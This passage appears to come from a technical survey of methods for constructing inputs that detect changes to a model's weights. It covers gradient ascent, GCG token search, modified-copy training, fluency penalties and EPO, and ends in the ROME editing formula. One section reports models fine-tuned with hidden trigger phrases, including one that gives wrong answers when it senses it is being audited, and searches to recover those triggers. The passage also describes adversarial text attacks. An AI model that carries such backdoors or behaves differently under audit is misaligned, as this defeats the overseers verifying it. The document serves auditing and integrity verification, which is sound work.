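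Aggregate scores remain the usual check on edited embedding models. In *TowerBridge* (2026), an AI agent running GPT-6 Astra directly edits the weights of models that place images and captions in a shared space. It accepts an edit only if a retrieval score on validation data rises by more than two standard errors and a proxy for image classification falls by at most 0.5 points. An edit can pass both tests while reordering the results of many queries, because gains on some queries offset losses on others. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they quantised CLIP, a model of the same kind. The top image changed for 24.6% of captions, but the share of captions whose top image was correct fell by only 1.3%.

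## Searching for the input

The search looks for inputs that score highly on an objective. Someone who has the model's weights can compute how small changes to an input affect its score and use this to raise the score step by step, while someone who can only send queries has to sample many inputs and keep the best.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

VerIDeep, the method of He and colleagues, starts from an ordinary photograph $v_0$ and repeats two operations on the current image $v$:

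$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\nabla_v S(v), \qquad v \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(v,\,0,\,255)$$

Each step of the search first moves every pixel in the direction that raises the sensitivity score $S$, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$. It then resets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 255 to 255. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the alteration becomes too large relative to the original photograph.

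On a face-recognition model, the score rose steeply and then levelled off while visible artefacts built up, so a tighter limit on the alteration keeps the image looking more natural but gives up some sensitivity. In a single-layer face recogniser, clipping left many pixels at 255, and the finished images were brighter than the originals. The search works with fractional pixel values, but most image files store whole numbers. Rounding can break a near-tie, so the searcher should score the image again afterwards.

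The costly part is $\nabla_v S$. The score is the squared length of $g$, the gradient of an output with respect to the weights, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_v S = 2\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial v}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

The table $\partial g/\partial v$ has one row per weight and one column per pixel, and its entries are second derivatives. For a model with one weight, one pixel and output $wv^2$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $v^2$, so $S = v^4$. The slope of $S$ is $2 \times 2v \times v^2 = 4v^3$, where $2v$ is the second derivative.

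Software computes the product with $g$ without building this table, by running a backward pass through the calculation that produced $g$. This requires keeping the intermediate results of both calculations in memory. A classifier with ten classes has ten gradients, and VerIDeep's algorithm loops over all of them. For the language model LLaMA-3-8B, Bai and colleagues measured 105 GB of memory for a search on the full gradient norm and 66 GB for ESF, which needs only first derivatives.

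VerIDeep could have avoided second derivatives in its tests, which counted only last-layer weights. For those weights, the score depends only on the output probabilities and the length of the last representation. The model computes both in a normal run, so one backward pass gives the score's slope with respect to the pixels.

Gradient ascent tends to strengthen whatever the starting image already activates. A neuron that outputs zero on the current image usually contributes nothing to the gradient, so the search gets no signal about how to activate it. The simplest remedy is to start from many different photographs.

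### From free vectors to tokens

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's *embedding*. These numbers can be changed by any amount, while a token can only be swapped for another token. RESF, the method of Hu and colleagues, searches over embeddings first and then over real tokens.

The *embedding stage* starts with the embeddings of 20 random tokens. It then adjusts these vectors freely for 500 steps to raise the objective, which rewards a steep entropy gradient and penalises high entropy. The resulting vectors generally match no token, so nobody could send them through an API.

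The *substitution stage* turns them into tokens with 200 steps of *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, or GCG. In its standard form, GCG uses the gradient to estimate what a swap would do. If $E_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $E_j$ that of a possible replacement and $\nabla J$ the slope of the objective at that position, the swap changes the objective by about

$$(E_j - E_i)\cdot\nabla J$$

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 3 million possible single-token swaps, and one gradient calculation estimates the effect of each. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist promising swaps, then scores some of them exactly and keeps the best.

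Exact scoring matters because swapping a token can move the embedding so far that the estimate from the slope is wrong. Suppose the current embedding is (1, 0) and the slope is (0.5, 2). The estimated gain is 1.5 for replacing the token with "river", at (0, 1), and 0.5 for replacing it with "stone", at (2, 0). If "river" lowers the score by 0.3 when the model is run and "stone" raises it by 0.4, GCG picks "stone".

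The same procedure works for any objective that assigns a text a single number and has a usable gradient, such as the divergence between two versions of a model or the margin by which one search result outscores another. RESF's objective takes a lot of compute because scoring each swap exactly requires a backward pass. The search took eight hours for 100 inputs on a 7-billion-weight model, which is 288 seconds per input, or about 0.4 seconds for each of the 700 steps. At that speed, it probably scored only a few swaps per step.

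Conversion to tokens usually loses some of the gain from the embedding stage. A searcher can measure the loss by recording the objective for the random starting tokens, the free vectors and the final tokens:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{J_{\text{tokens}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

Suppose the objective is 2 at the start and 10 for the free vectors. If replacing each vector with its nearest token gives 3, that keeps an eighth of the gain. If substitutions then raise the score to 7, the final text keeps five eighths. Hu and colleagues do not report the corresponding values for their search. Their detection rates show that the finished inputs work, but not whether the embedding stage helped. Running substitution alone from the same starting tokens, with the same total computing time, would test whether it did.

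An input can lose its effect in two more ways when it is sent to the served model. The tokeniser may split the finished text differently from the way the search assembled it, for example by merging "pass" and "word" into one token, so the searcher should convert the tokens to text and back and discard any input whose tokens change. A chat service also wraps each query in its own markers and instructions, which the search should include if the searcher knows them.

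A single input can be optimised to test several output tokens. Hu and colleagues optimise the input for the first output token, then append that token to the input and optimise for the next one as well. On poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B models tuned with LoRA, optimising for three tokens raised the detection rate with a single input from 42% to 69%. Each extra token requires another full round of optimisation.

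### When both versions are at hand

The search takes less compute when both versions of the model are available. The searcher runs the input through each version and uses gradient ascent to increase the actual difference between their outputs, or between their similarity scores. Each step takes two forward and two backward passes and no second derivatives.

The search needs a starting input on which the two versions of the model already give different outputs. Where the outputs are identical, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is also zero and the search has no direction to follow. A sensible approach is to run a large pool of ordinary inputs through both versions and start from those with the largest divergence. For a narrow edit, the pool may contain no such inputs: if the edit affects one ordinary input in 10,000, a random pool of 1,000 will include no affected inputs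 about 90% of the time. Texts about the edited fact, or similar to the fine-tuning data, are better starting points for these edits.

The search can also find an input that is specific to one weight change. Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data in a different order produces two different sets of weights, and an input may expose a quirk of only one run. Such an input is useful to an engineer looking for faults in the weights about to be released, but misleading to someone who wants to know what this kind of weight change does in general.

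The guard is to repeat the edit several times, giving changed weights $\theta'_1, \dots, \theta'_K$, and to maximise the smallest gap:

$$\max_x\ \min_k\ D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_{\theta'_k}(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the chosen divergence. Averaging the gaps would be a weaker guard against inputs that respond to only one of the repeats. For example, an input with gaps of 0.9, 0 and 0 averages 0.3, so it would beat an input with a gap of 0.25 on all three repeats. Testing the input on a further repeat, kept out of the search, then shows whether it generalises.

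### Training against modified copies

Someone who has only the original model can make plausible changes to it and use the modified copies to search for an input. *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as MiSentry. According to Hoque and colleagues, it uses meta-learning to optimise an input across a collection of modified models so that the input is also sensitive to changes outside that collection. MiSentry keeps the entropy of the original model's output within a range taken from ordinary images, by default between their 10th and 90th percentiles.

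The copies used in the search determine which kinds of change the resulting input is tuned to expose. CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, the code released with MiSentry, can produce models altered by fine-tuning, retraining, pruning, quantisation, distillation (training a model to imitate another), planted triggers, unlearning and continued learning on new data. A searcher should keep at least one whole kind out of the search and use it for testing. Responding to new pruned copies is an easy test for an input found using pruned copies. If the input also responds to unlearned copies, and the search used none, it is more likely to catch a change that nobody anticipated.

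Published results for MiSentry differ widely. The supplement to *SDBF Steep Decision Boundary Fingerprinting* (2025) compares methods on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using one query per test. Two rows of its table show what the collection adds over VerIDeep's gradient norm.

| Method | Last-layer fine-tuning | Unlearning | Pruning | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified copies (MiSentry) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 91.3% | 92.5% |
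| Gradient norm (VerIDeep) | 35.4% | 43.1% | 72.2% | 81.2% |

Hoque and colleagues, by contrast, found that MiSentry's images changed label only 20.8% of the time, and the gradient norm's images 13.0%. These are averages over six kinds of modification and nine combinations of architecture and dataset, so they are not directly comparable with the ImageNet figures. MiSentry beat the gradient norm on average in both comparisons, so the evidence that it is better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it is. Neither set of figures shows how much the advantage depends on the collection containing the same kind of change as the test.

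Each step requires one forward and one backward pass for each copy in use, and again needs no second derivatives. Storage can limit the search more than computation does. Thirty full copies of a 7-billion-weight model take about 420 GB at 16 bits per weight, but a copy changed by LoRA requires storing only its two thin matrices.

Noisy copies of the model can also replace the gradient norm. When small Gaussian noise is added to the weights, the squared change in the output is, on average, a fixed multiple of $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, as the formula for random changes implies. The search can maximize that average using only first derivatives, but the estimate is noisy. For a single output, the typical error is about 50% with eight copies and about 25% with 32. The search should draw fresh noise at each step to avoid fitting one particular set of noise samples.

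Extra constraints on the input can make the search fail. MAZE, which Hoque and colleagues also optimised against modified copies, returned the original image unaltered in 1,178 of 4,500 cases because it found no version that met all its conditions. Reported results should include how often this happened, since unaltered images lower the measured sensitivity.

### Searching without gradients

A searcher without access to the weights can still look for near-ties among ordinary queries. Chauvin and colleagues sent each short prompt three times and kept those whose answers varied. They needed roughly 50 to 570 queries to find each useful prompt.

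This filter is most likely to keep prompts whose top two answers are almost equally probable. Three queries reveal both answers 75% of the time if the split is even, but only 27% of the time if it is 90 to 10. The search needs fewer queries if the service returns token probabilities, because one query per prompt then shows the gap between the top two tokens.

Searching for similarity judgements takes even fewer queries when an API returns the representations themselves. With 1,000 queries, one for each of 1,000 texts, a searcher can compute every cosine offline and compare 498.5 million triplets of one text and two candidates. For each text, sorting the other 999 by similarity puts near-ties next to each other. Dividing each lead (the difference between the two candidates' cosines with the text) by the distance between the candidates' rescaled representations screens out most near-duplicates.

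Sampling can find only inputs that the sampler produces, so a set of short random prompts may include many near-ties but no prompts about the edited fact. A near-tie also shows only how small a shift would change the answer, not how large a shift a weight change would cause.

### Choosing inputs that complement each other

The highest-scoring inputs often respond to the same weights, so the top five together may detect few weight changes that the top one misses. VerIDeep and ESF both generate a pool of sensitive inputs and then select a varied set from it.

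VerIDeep's *Maximum Active-Neuron Cover* records which neurons each input activates. It first picks the input that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most neurons that no chosen input activates. Finding the best set is computationally intractable for large pools, but this greedy rule always covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best set of the same size.

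ESF's *Max Coverage Strategy* compares representations instead. Bai and colleagues pick one input at random, then repeatedly add the input that is farthest from its nearest already-chosen neighbour. This suits current language models, in which few neurons output exactly zero.

Suppose a pool contains four inputs, a set has room for two, and the last hidden layer has five neurons. Both rules happen to start with P.

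| Input | Representation | Active neurons | Length | Neurons added to P's | Distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 2, 2, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 4.12 | – | – |
| Q | (2, 3, 2, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 4.12 | 0 | 1.41 |
| R | (0, 0, 1, 3, 0) | 3, 4 | 3.16 | 1 | 4.80 |
| S | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 4, 5 | 1.41 | 2 | 4.36 |

Ranking by length alone would select P and Q, which respond to the same weights. Neuron cover selects P and S because S adds neurons 4 and 5. Distance selects P and R, which respond three times as strongly as P and S to a change in the weights leaving neuron 4, but not at all to a change confined to the weights leaving neuron 5. Neuron cover counts barely active and strongly active neurons equally, while distance can leave a neuron uncovered.

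In both papers, selected pairs of inputs detected more changes than random pairs. In the attack on stop signs by He and colleagues, two images chosen by neuron cover detected 99.97% of changes, compared with 92.9% for two random images from the sensitive pool and 10.6% for two ordinary photographs. For poisoned Qwen-2.5-0.5B models with changes in the last three layers, Bai and colleagues detected 47.6% with one input. Two inputs would detect 72.5% if they succeeded independently, but random pairs detected only 61.6% because the inputs tended to detect the same modified models. Pairs chosen by distance detected 88.2%.

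The theoretical case for the distance rule is weaker than these results. Bai and colleagues start from an upper bound on the probability that any representation exceeds a certain length, but conclude from it that at least one almost certainly does. A better argument is that inputs whose representations point in different directions leave fewer rank-one changes undetected. Distance is an imperfect measure of this difference in direction, because the vectors $a$ and $-a$ are far apart, yet the same last-layer change moves their logits by equal and opposite amounts. The absolute value of their cosine would show that they are redundant.

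A searcher with modified copies of the model can apply the greedy rule to them directly, listing the copies that each input can be used to detect instead of the neurons it activates. The final set of inputs then needs testing on copies that were not used in the search.

### Choosing a procedure

The table lists a starting point for each situation. The search mainly requires computing time for someone who has the weights, and queries to the model for someone who doesn't.

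| Access | Weight change | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | Known | Run a pool through both and keep the largest gaps | Climb the actual difference and test on a repeat of the edit |
| Original weights | Unknown, but of a few likely kinds | Score a pool on a handful of modified copies | Optimise against many copies, leaving one kind out |
| Original weights | Unknown, could be anything | Use a score that needs first derivatives only, then select a varied set | Climb the gradient norm over all layers, then select a varied set |
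| Queries that return labels or tokens | Unknown | Repeat short prompts and keep those whose answers vary | Sample more prompts and repeat each more often |
| Queries that return representations | Unknown | Look for near-tied triplets in a pool of 1,000 texts | Enlarge the pool with texts from the system's real use |

For large language models, generating the pool can take most of the computing time. Bai and colleagues made 2,500 candidates per model and kept the 500 most sensitive. They measured 299 seconds per input for LLaMA-3-8B on two GPUs, so making 2,500 candidates one after another would take nearly nine days. Using the full gradient norm would take about 29 days. Someone who needs only five inputs can start with a much smaller pool.

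### Controls

A high detection rate is weak evidence that the search helped unless the same test has also been run on inputs that nobody optimised. Random inputs, such as the random tokens RESF starts from, show how much of the sensitivity comes only from an input being unusual. Ordinary inputs show what a user would notice without any search. Both should get the same number of queries and the same statistical test as the constructed inputs.

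Natural inputs used for comparison should go through the same selection as the optimised ones. Bai and colleagues compare the most sensitive fifth of their optimised inputs with natural inputs, which is a fair test of the whole method but doesn't separate the effect of optimisation from that of selection. Scoring 2,500 natural texts and keeping the 500 most sensitive would show how much the optimisation adds. It would also take far less compute than optimisation, since each text needs only one pass through the model.

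The remaining control is a second, unmodified copy of the model, served on different hardware or alongside other requests. Any change the test detects in this copy is a false alarm. When both the original and changed versions are available, the searcher can also run the whole search with the unmodified copy in place of the changed version. A real change has to produce a gap larger than the largest one found in that search.

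The same decision rule has to be applied to the unmodified copy and the suspect model. ESF reports tampering if any input in the set fails. When Bai and colleagues served an unmodified model with more random sampling than they had recorded, they reported false-alarm rates of 11.2% with one input and 2.8% with five. Under ESF's rule, adding inputs can't lower the rate, and five independent inputs at 11.2% each would raise a false alarm about 45% of the time. Either the experiment used a different rule or one of the figures is wrong.

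## Keeping constructed text fluent

A finished RESF input consists of real tokens, but the method's objective does not reward putting them in a natural order. A text search that maximises only sensitivity usually produces near-gibberish. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the text fluent, but each either weakens the effect or lets odd text through.

### When fluency matters

To find out whether customers will notice an edit to a model, an engineer needs inputs that resemble customers' queries. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for text that would make a language model predict the word "dog". The most effective text began "canine reading Bh triv" and continued with stray punctuation. Customers would not notice an edit that changed the model's behaviour only on strings like that.

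A company that monitors a cooperative provider's endpoint can use gibberish, because the provider has no reason to treat strange queries differently and a meaningless string can reveal a weight change just as well as a sentence can. Fluency matters if the provider might cheat, because strange queries are easier to single out.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) add that fluent inputs should reveal more about how a model works and represent more general patterns of behaviour. This is plausible, but they assume it without testing it.

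### Perplexity

The usual measure of fluency is how well a language model predicts the text. For a text of $n$ tokens, the *cross-entropy* per token is

$$C(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and the *perplexity* is $\exp(C)$. With natural logarithms, the unit of cross-entropy is the *nat*.

If each word in "The shop closed early" is one token, a language model might give "The" a probability of 0.1 at the start, "shop" 0.02 after "The", "closed" 0.05 after "The shop", and "early" 0.2 after "The shop closed". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 3.91, 3.00 and 1.61. Their average is 2.70 nats, so the perplexity is about 15, the same as if every token had been one of 15 equally likely choices.

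If "purple" replaces "early" and has a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy rises to 5.76 nats and the perplexity to 316. In a 40-token text, the same replacement would add only 0.31 nats to the cross-entropy and raise the perplexity by about a third, so a long text can have a low perplexity and still contain a bizarre word.

The threshold for low cross-entropy depends on the length of the text and the model that scores it. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, to score 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large text collection. The average was 3.7 nats per token, a perplexity of 40, with a standard deviation of 1.1 nats. They treat anything below 6 nats as ordinary.

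That limit shows why an unconstrained search misses fluent text. A 12-token sequence that averages below 6 nats per token has a probability of at least $e^{-72}$. Probabilities add up to one, so at most $e^{72}$, or about 2 × 10³¹, such sequences can exist. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ 12-token sequences, so fewer than one in 10²⁵ is fluent by this standard.

### Penalising improbable tokens

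The most direct remedy is to subtract the cross-entropy from the objective. If $E(x)$ is the effect that the searcher wants, such as a divergence between two versions of a model, the search maximises

$$J(x) = E(x) - \lambda\,C(x)$$

Suppose one candidate has an effect of 3.0 at 8 nats per token and another has 2.4 at 4 nats per token. At $\lambda = 0.1$ they score 2.2 and 2.0, so the search keeps the first, less fluent text. At $\lambda = 0.2$ they score 1.4 and 1.6, so it keeps the second. Both score 1.8 at $\lambda = 0.15$, which is the difference in effect (0.6) divided by the difference in nats per token (4).

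A fluency weight that suits one objective can be useless for another. In the help-desk example, a cosine margin of 0.002 determined which page the tool returned. With $\lambda = 0.15$, a single nat would count 75 times as much as that margin, so the search would optimise little besides fluency.

A strong penalty also favours repetitive text, because after a few repeats a model gives a high probability to the next "the" in "the the the the". Graham and colleagues therefore accept only texts between 3 and 9 nats, a range they chose to match human writing. The upper limit is lenient. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and is nearly five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different models and texts.

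The searcher also has to choose which model scores fluency. If the weight change came from fine-tuning, the changed model will assign unusually high probability to text like its fine-tuning data and so penalise that text too little. The original model or a third model is safer. A gradient search needs a scorer that uses the same tokeniser as the model under test.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) adds such a penalty to a search for texts that a classifier mislabels. The search scores every vocabulary token at every position and turns the scores into probabilities. At each position, it feeds the classifier a blend of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, with random noise that keeps the blend close to a single token. After 100 steps of gradient descent on the scores, it samples up to 100 token sequences from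 the probabilities and stops when one changes the label.

One example from Guo and colleagues starts from a news item about the European Commission and Turkey's accession talks. With the penalty, the altered text described a "eurozone Union" approving accession talks with Barcelona. Without it, the text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". The penalty kept the words and grammar intact but did not preserve the meaning. Guo and colleagues show only two such comparisons and do not measure how much the penalty helps on average.

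### Restricting the substitutions

A search can also exclude improbable tokens outright instead of penalising them. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, built sentences by replacing one word at a time. When the models involved included GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they considered only words with a log-probability of at least −10 (about one in 22,000) given the preceding words. If fewer than ten words qualified, they lowered the threshold in steps of 5. They did this to save computation, but the rule also keeps out the least likely words. In the shop example, it would allow "early" and exclude "purple".

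A rule based only on the preceding words can allow a replacement that doesn't fit what follows. "Moon" is plausible after "The", but "The moon closed early" is odd. The probability limit also applies to each word separately, so a sentence in which every word only just passes can have a perplexity of 22,000. The limit may also exclude the words that matter most, such as the name of an obscure person the edit concerns, because they are too improbable.

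*Masked* language models, which fill in a blank from the words on both sides, avoid the first of these problems. Guo and colleagues point out two other problems. The search has to replace tokens one after another in an arbitrary order, and a word made of several tokens requires testing combinations. With 50 candidates for each token, a three-token word has 125,000 combinations.

### Staying close to a starting sentence

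A search can also start from an ordinary sentence and penalise changes in meaning. Guo and colleagues measure the change with *BERTScore*, which matches every token of the original with its most similar token in the new text:

$$R = \sum_i w_i \max_j\, v_i \cdot v'_j$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v'_j$ are the representations of the tokens in the original and altered texts. The weights $w_i$ add up to one and are larger for rarer words. The penalty is proportional to $1 - R$.

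On a news classification task, the method cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. A separate sentence encoder gave the original and altered texts an average cosine similarity of 0.82.

An altered sentence can score as highly similar to the original even when its meaning is reversed. In one test of whether a second sentence follows from a first, the first said that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits, and the second was "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The search replaced "no" with "varying", and the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". Guo and colleagues list this as a successful attack, but the altered sentence no longer denies that limits exist, so the new answer is arguably right. BERTScore is poorly suited to catching such changes because it gives little weight to common words such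 as "no" and "not".

A change in meaning matters less for sensitive inputs, because both versions of the model get the same wording and can still be compared. Meaning has to stay fixed only when the searcher relies on a human label, as with triplets that contain one relevant and one irrelevant document. The searcher should then measure similarity in meaning with a separate model, because the weight change alters the representations of the model under test.

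The method also cannot insert or delete tokens. It can replace "a" with "an" to fit a new noun, but if the noun needs an extra word, the sentence stays ungrammatical.

### Keeping a frontier of texts

Choosing $\lambda$ in advance is difficult because nobody knows how much a given gain in fluency will reduce the effect. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization* (EPO), Thompson and colleagues' method, searches with several values of $\lambda$ at once, so the user can choose one afterwards.

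EPO keeps eight texts, one for each of eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. In every round it uses gradients to shortlist 512 replacement tokens per position, makes 32 single-token variants of each text and scores all 256. For each weight, it keeps the variant with the highest penalised score. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one text and rebuilds the set from that one, which helps it escape local optima. A run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one GPU.

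The result is a *frontier*, a set of texts in which no text is both more fluent and more effective than another. The table shows part of the frontier for texts meant to make Pythia-12B predict "grand" next. The lead is the logit of "grand" minus the highest logit of any other token.

| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Lead of "grand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | 47 | 3.8 | −2.22 |
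| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 115 | 4.7 | 3.48 |
| Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 211 | 5.4 | 4.23 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 1,481 | 7.3 | 4.87 |

Moving from the first text to the second lowers fluency by 0.9 nats and raises the lead by 5.7. Moving from the second text to the last lowers fluency by another 2.6 nats and raises the lead by only 1.4. Given these figures, a searcher would probably stop at the second or third text. Among these four, a fluency weight of 2 selects the second text and a weight of 1 selects the third.

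Near-ties may be possible with even more fluent text, because the lead only has to be close to zero rather than large. In the run for "dog", changing the last word of a fairly fluent text from "a" to "your" moved the lead from −1.58 to 0.97 and raised the perplexity only from 72 to 91. The prompts about Paris and Lyon were also ordinary English.

EPO's results vary a lot between runs. In 60 runs that tried to activate one neuron of Pythia-12B, the strongest activation below 5 nats ranged from 0 to 8.6. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to single-token swaps. When an important word has two tokens, replacing only one of them ruins the word, so the search never reaches a better word that requires replacing both.

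They also compared EPO with searching real text. For 50 random directions at each of seven layers, they looked for the text whose representation pointed most strongly in that direction. EPO did better when any text was allowed, but scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better when the text's cross-entropy had to be below 6 nats. An EPO run processes fewer than a million tokens of candidates, so it takes less compute for a single target, but one scan can serve thousands of targets.

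By contrast, for a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", EPO at about 4 nats found activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text. It did this partly by combining phrases that writers seldom use together. A searcher who needs fluent inputs should still scan real text first and use the best result as the baseline for constructed text.

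Graham and colleagues tried to help EPO when it gets stuck by having other models change many tokens at once. In *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 rounds. In *EPO-Inpainting*, a model that fills in blanks rewrites most of the text every 15 rounds, but keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the effect and a random selection of the others.

One test compared how strongly each method could activate chosen features inside a model, counting only texts between 3 and 9 nats. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, so the improvement may be small.

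Another task was to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a model would predict a different word later. About 76% of EPO-Assist's sentences fell in the accepted range, compared with 40% of EPO's and none of those from GCG, which has no fluency penalty. GPT-4o working alone did best when Graham and colleagues told it the target word, beating EPO on 87.5% of the stories. On the feature task, where it had only a description and some examples, it lost to EPO on 97% of the features.

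This suggests different starting points for different weight changes. If the searcher can describe the change in words, as with a factual edit, a capable language model can write fluent candidates and the two versions of the model can score them. Quantisation can't be described this way, so the search needs gradients or a large pool of real text.

Fluent text can also achieve its effect through a trivial shortcut. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, EPO had inserted the target word into the sentence, and EPO-Assist did so in 2 of 20. Banning that word from the search is an easy remedy. Similarly, someone looking for an edit's side effects can ban the name of the edited subject.

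Hidden triggers proved much harder to find. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, then used EPO to search for text that produced the wrong answers. EPO recovered one-token phrases in 5.1% of cases and never recovered phrases of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues explain that the objective gives no signal until the whole phrase is present. Another model's trigger was any sign that someone was auditing it. For this model, they gave EPO an internal direction trained to recognise the trigger. The resulting texts produced wrong answers nearly every time, but training the direction required examples of the trigger.

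### Climbing from natural sentences

Golan and colleagues used a floor on fluency instead of a penalty. They wanted pairs of sentences about which two language models disagree, as in the earlier work on controversial images. Each search started from a natural eight-word sentence $n$ from Reddit and looked for a sentence $s$ that solves

$$\min_s\ \log p_A(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_B(s) \ge \log p_B(n)$$

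The search replaced words in a sentence to make it as improbable as possible under model A while keeping it at least as probable as the original under model B. It visited the eight word positions in turn, looked for the best replacement at each from a vocabulary of 29,157 words, and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. One search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which lowered the probability under ELECTRA and slightly raised it under GPT-2.

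The constraint ensures that the probability model B assigns to the sentence does not fall, but the sentence may still sound unnatural. In a study of nine language models, 100 people judged which sentence in a pair they were more likely to encounter. For every model, they tended to choose the natural sentence over an altered one to which the model assigned at least as high a probability. For one pair of altered sentences, GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second.

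GPT-2 gave the antelope sentence about 5 nats per word, which is unremarkable by the standards above. Graham and colleagues, by contrast, had five people rate 80 rewritten sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between their average ratings and fluency measured by cross-entropy. But those sentences came from four methods of very different fluency, so a high correlation mainly required separating good prose from bad. Golan and colleagues' test was harder because their search could exploit errors in a model's probabilities.

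A second, independently trained model can catch many of these errors. RoBERTa gave the antelope sentence a far lower probability than the other one, which matched the people's judgements. But an original model and its edited version are poor checks on each other because they share nearly all of their weights and therefore most of their errors. The searcher should score fluency with at least one unrelated model and have people read the final texts.

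Starting sentences that were less probable than average usually led to stronger disagreements. To avoid a set of only unusual sentences, Golan and colleagues took starting sentences from each tenth of the probability range.

They also tried selecting real sentences without altering them. Random pairs of sentences showed no significant differences in how well the models predicted people's choices. Pairs chosen because two models disagreed about them did, and altered sentences separated the models further. Selection keeps the text natural. However, these nine models differed far more than a model and its edited version do, so finding sentences that separate those two would require a much larger pool.

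### What naturalness costs in sensitivity

However good the constraint, a set of sensitive inputs can't have the same distribution as ordinary ones. Hoque and colleagues prove this for any type of input. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a weight change drawn from some collection flips the model's answer on input $x$. Let $P_F$ be the distribution of constructed inputs and $P_G$ that of ordinary ones. If constructed inputs flip more often by $D$ on average, then

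$$D = \sum_x \big(P_F(x) - P_G(x)\big)\,s(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,P_F(x) > P_G(x)} \big(P_F(x) - P_G(x)\big) = D_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The inequality holds because leaving out the negative terms can't lower the sum and $s(x)$ is at most one. The final sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions. SDBF's images flipped about 42 percentage points more often than ordinary images, so this distance was at least about 0.42. Sensitive inputs can therefore be recognised, at least as a group.

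The theorem allows every individual input to look ordinary. Suppose a weight change flips the answers to 5% of real customer queries, and the searcher keeps only those queries. The flip rate is then 100%, and $D$ and the total variation are both 0.95, even though customers wrote every query in the set. Such a set proves that ordinary queries can expose the change, but measuring how often they do requires a random sample of queries.

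The bound also doesn't imply that inputs are natural when $D$ is small, because a search can produce gibberish that flips no more often than ordinary text.

Experiments on images give an idea of how much constraining inputs reduces their sensitivity to weight changes. Narrowing MiSentry's entropy range to the middle fifth cut its flip rate on one classifier from 26.8% to 17.6%, but Hoque and colleagues found that removing only the top and bottom tenths left the rate at 24.0%. MAZE had a flip rate of 6.9% on the same classifier, and its images on average flipped barely more often than ordinary ones.

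In this case, a moderate constraint kept most of the sensitivity, while the strictest removed nearly all of the advantage over ordinary images. The figures may not apply to text, because an entropy limit restricts the model's output, whereas a perplexity limit restricts the input. Even a fluent input can leave two next words almost equally likely.

None of the four text studies measured how often answers flip after a weight change at different levels of fluency. EPO's frontier offers a simple way to do so. A searcher with both versions of a model could take the text found at each fluency weight, measure its flip rate on fresh repeats of the edit, and plot that rate against perplexity. Adding the most sensitive real sentences from a scan to the same plot would show whether constructed text flips answers more often than real text at the fluency the task requires.

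## Inputs that expose model editing and unlearning

Editing and unlearning methods compute their weight changes from chosen facts, texts or target vectors. Anyone who knows the method can therefore work out roughly which inputs the change affects most and start a search from those.

### The ROME formula

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, changes one matrix in one layer of a language model. Each layer contains a small network, the *MLP*, that processes one token at a time. ROME edits the MLP's last matrix, $W$, which turns an inner vector $k$ into an output $Wk$ that the model adds to the token's representation. The vector $k$ is usually interpreted as a *key* that encodes the subject and its context, and $W$ as retrieving the fact stored under that key. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto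 and colleagues, 2026) also adopts this interpretation.

Suppose an editor wants the model to state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME takes the key $k_*$ that the model computes at the last token of the subject, "Tower", and finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Rome". The edited matrix must turn $k_*$ into $v_*$ while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. Let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over a large sample of ordinary text. Minimising the average squared shift under that constraint gives

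$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

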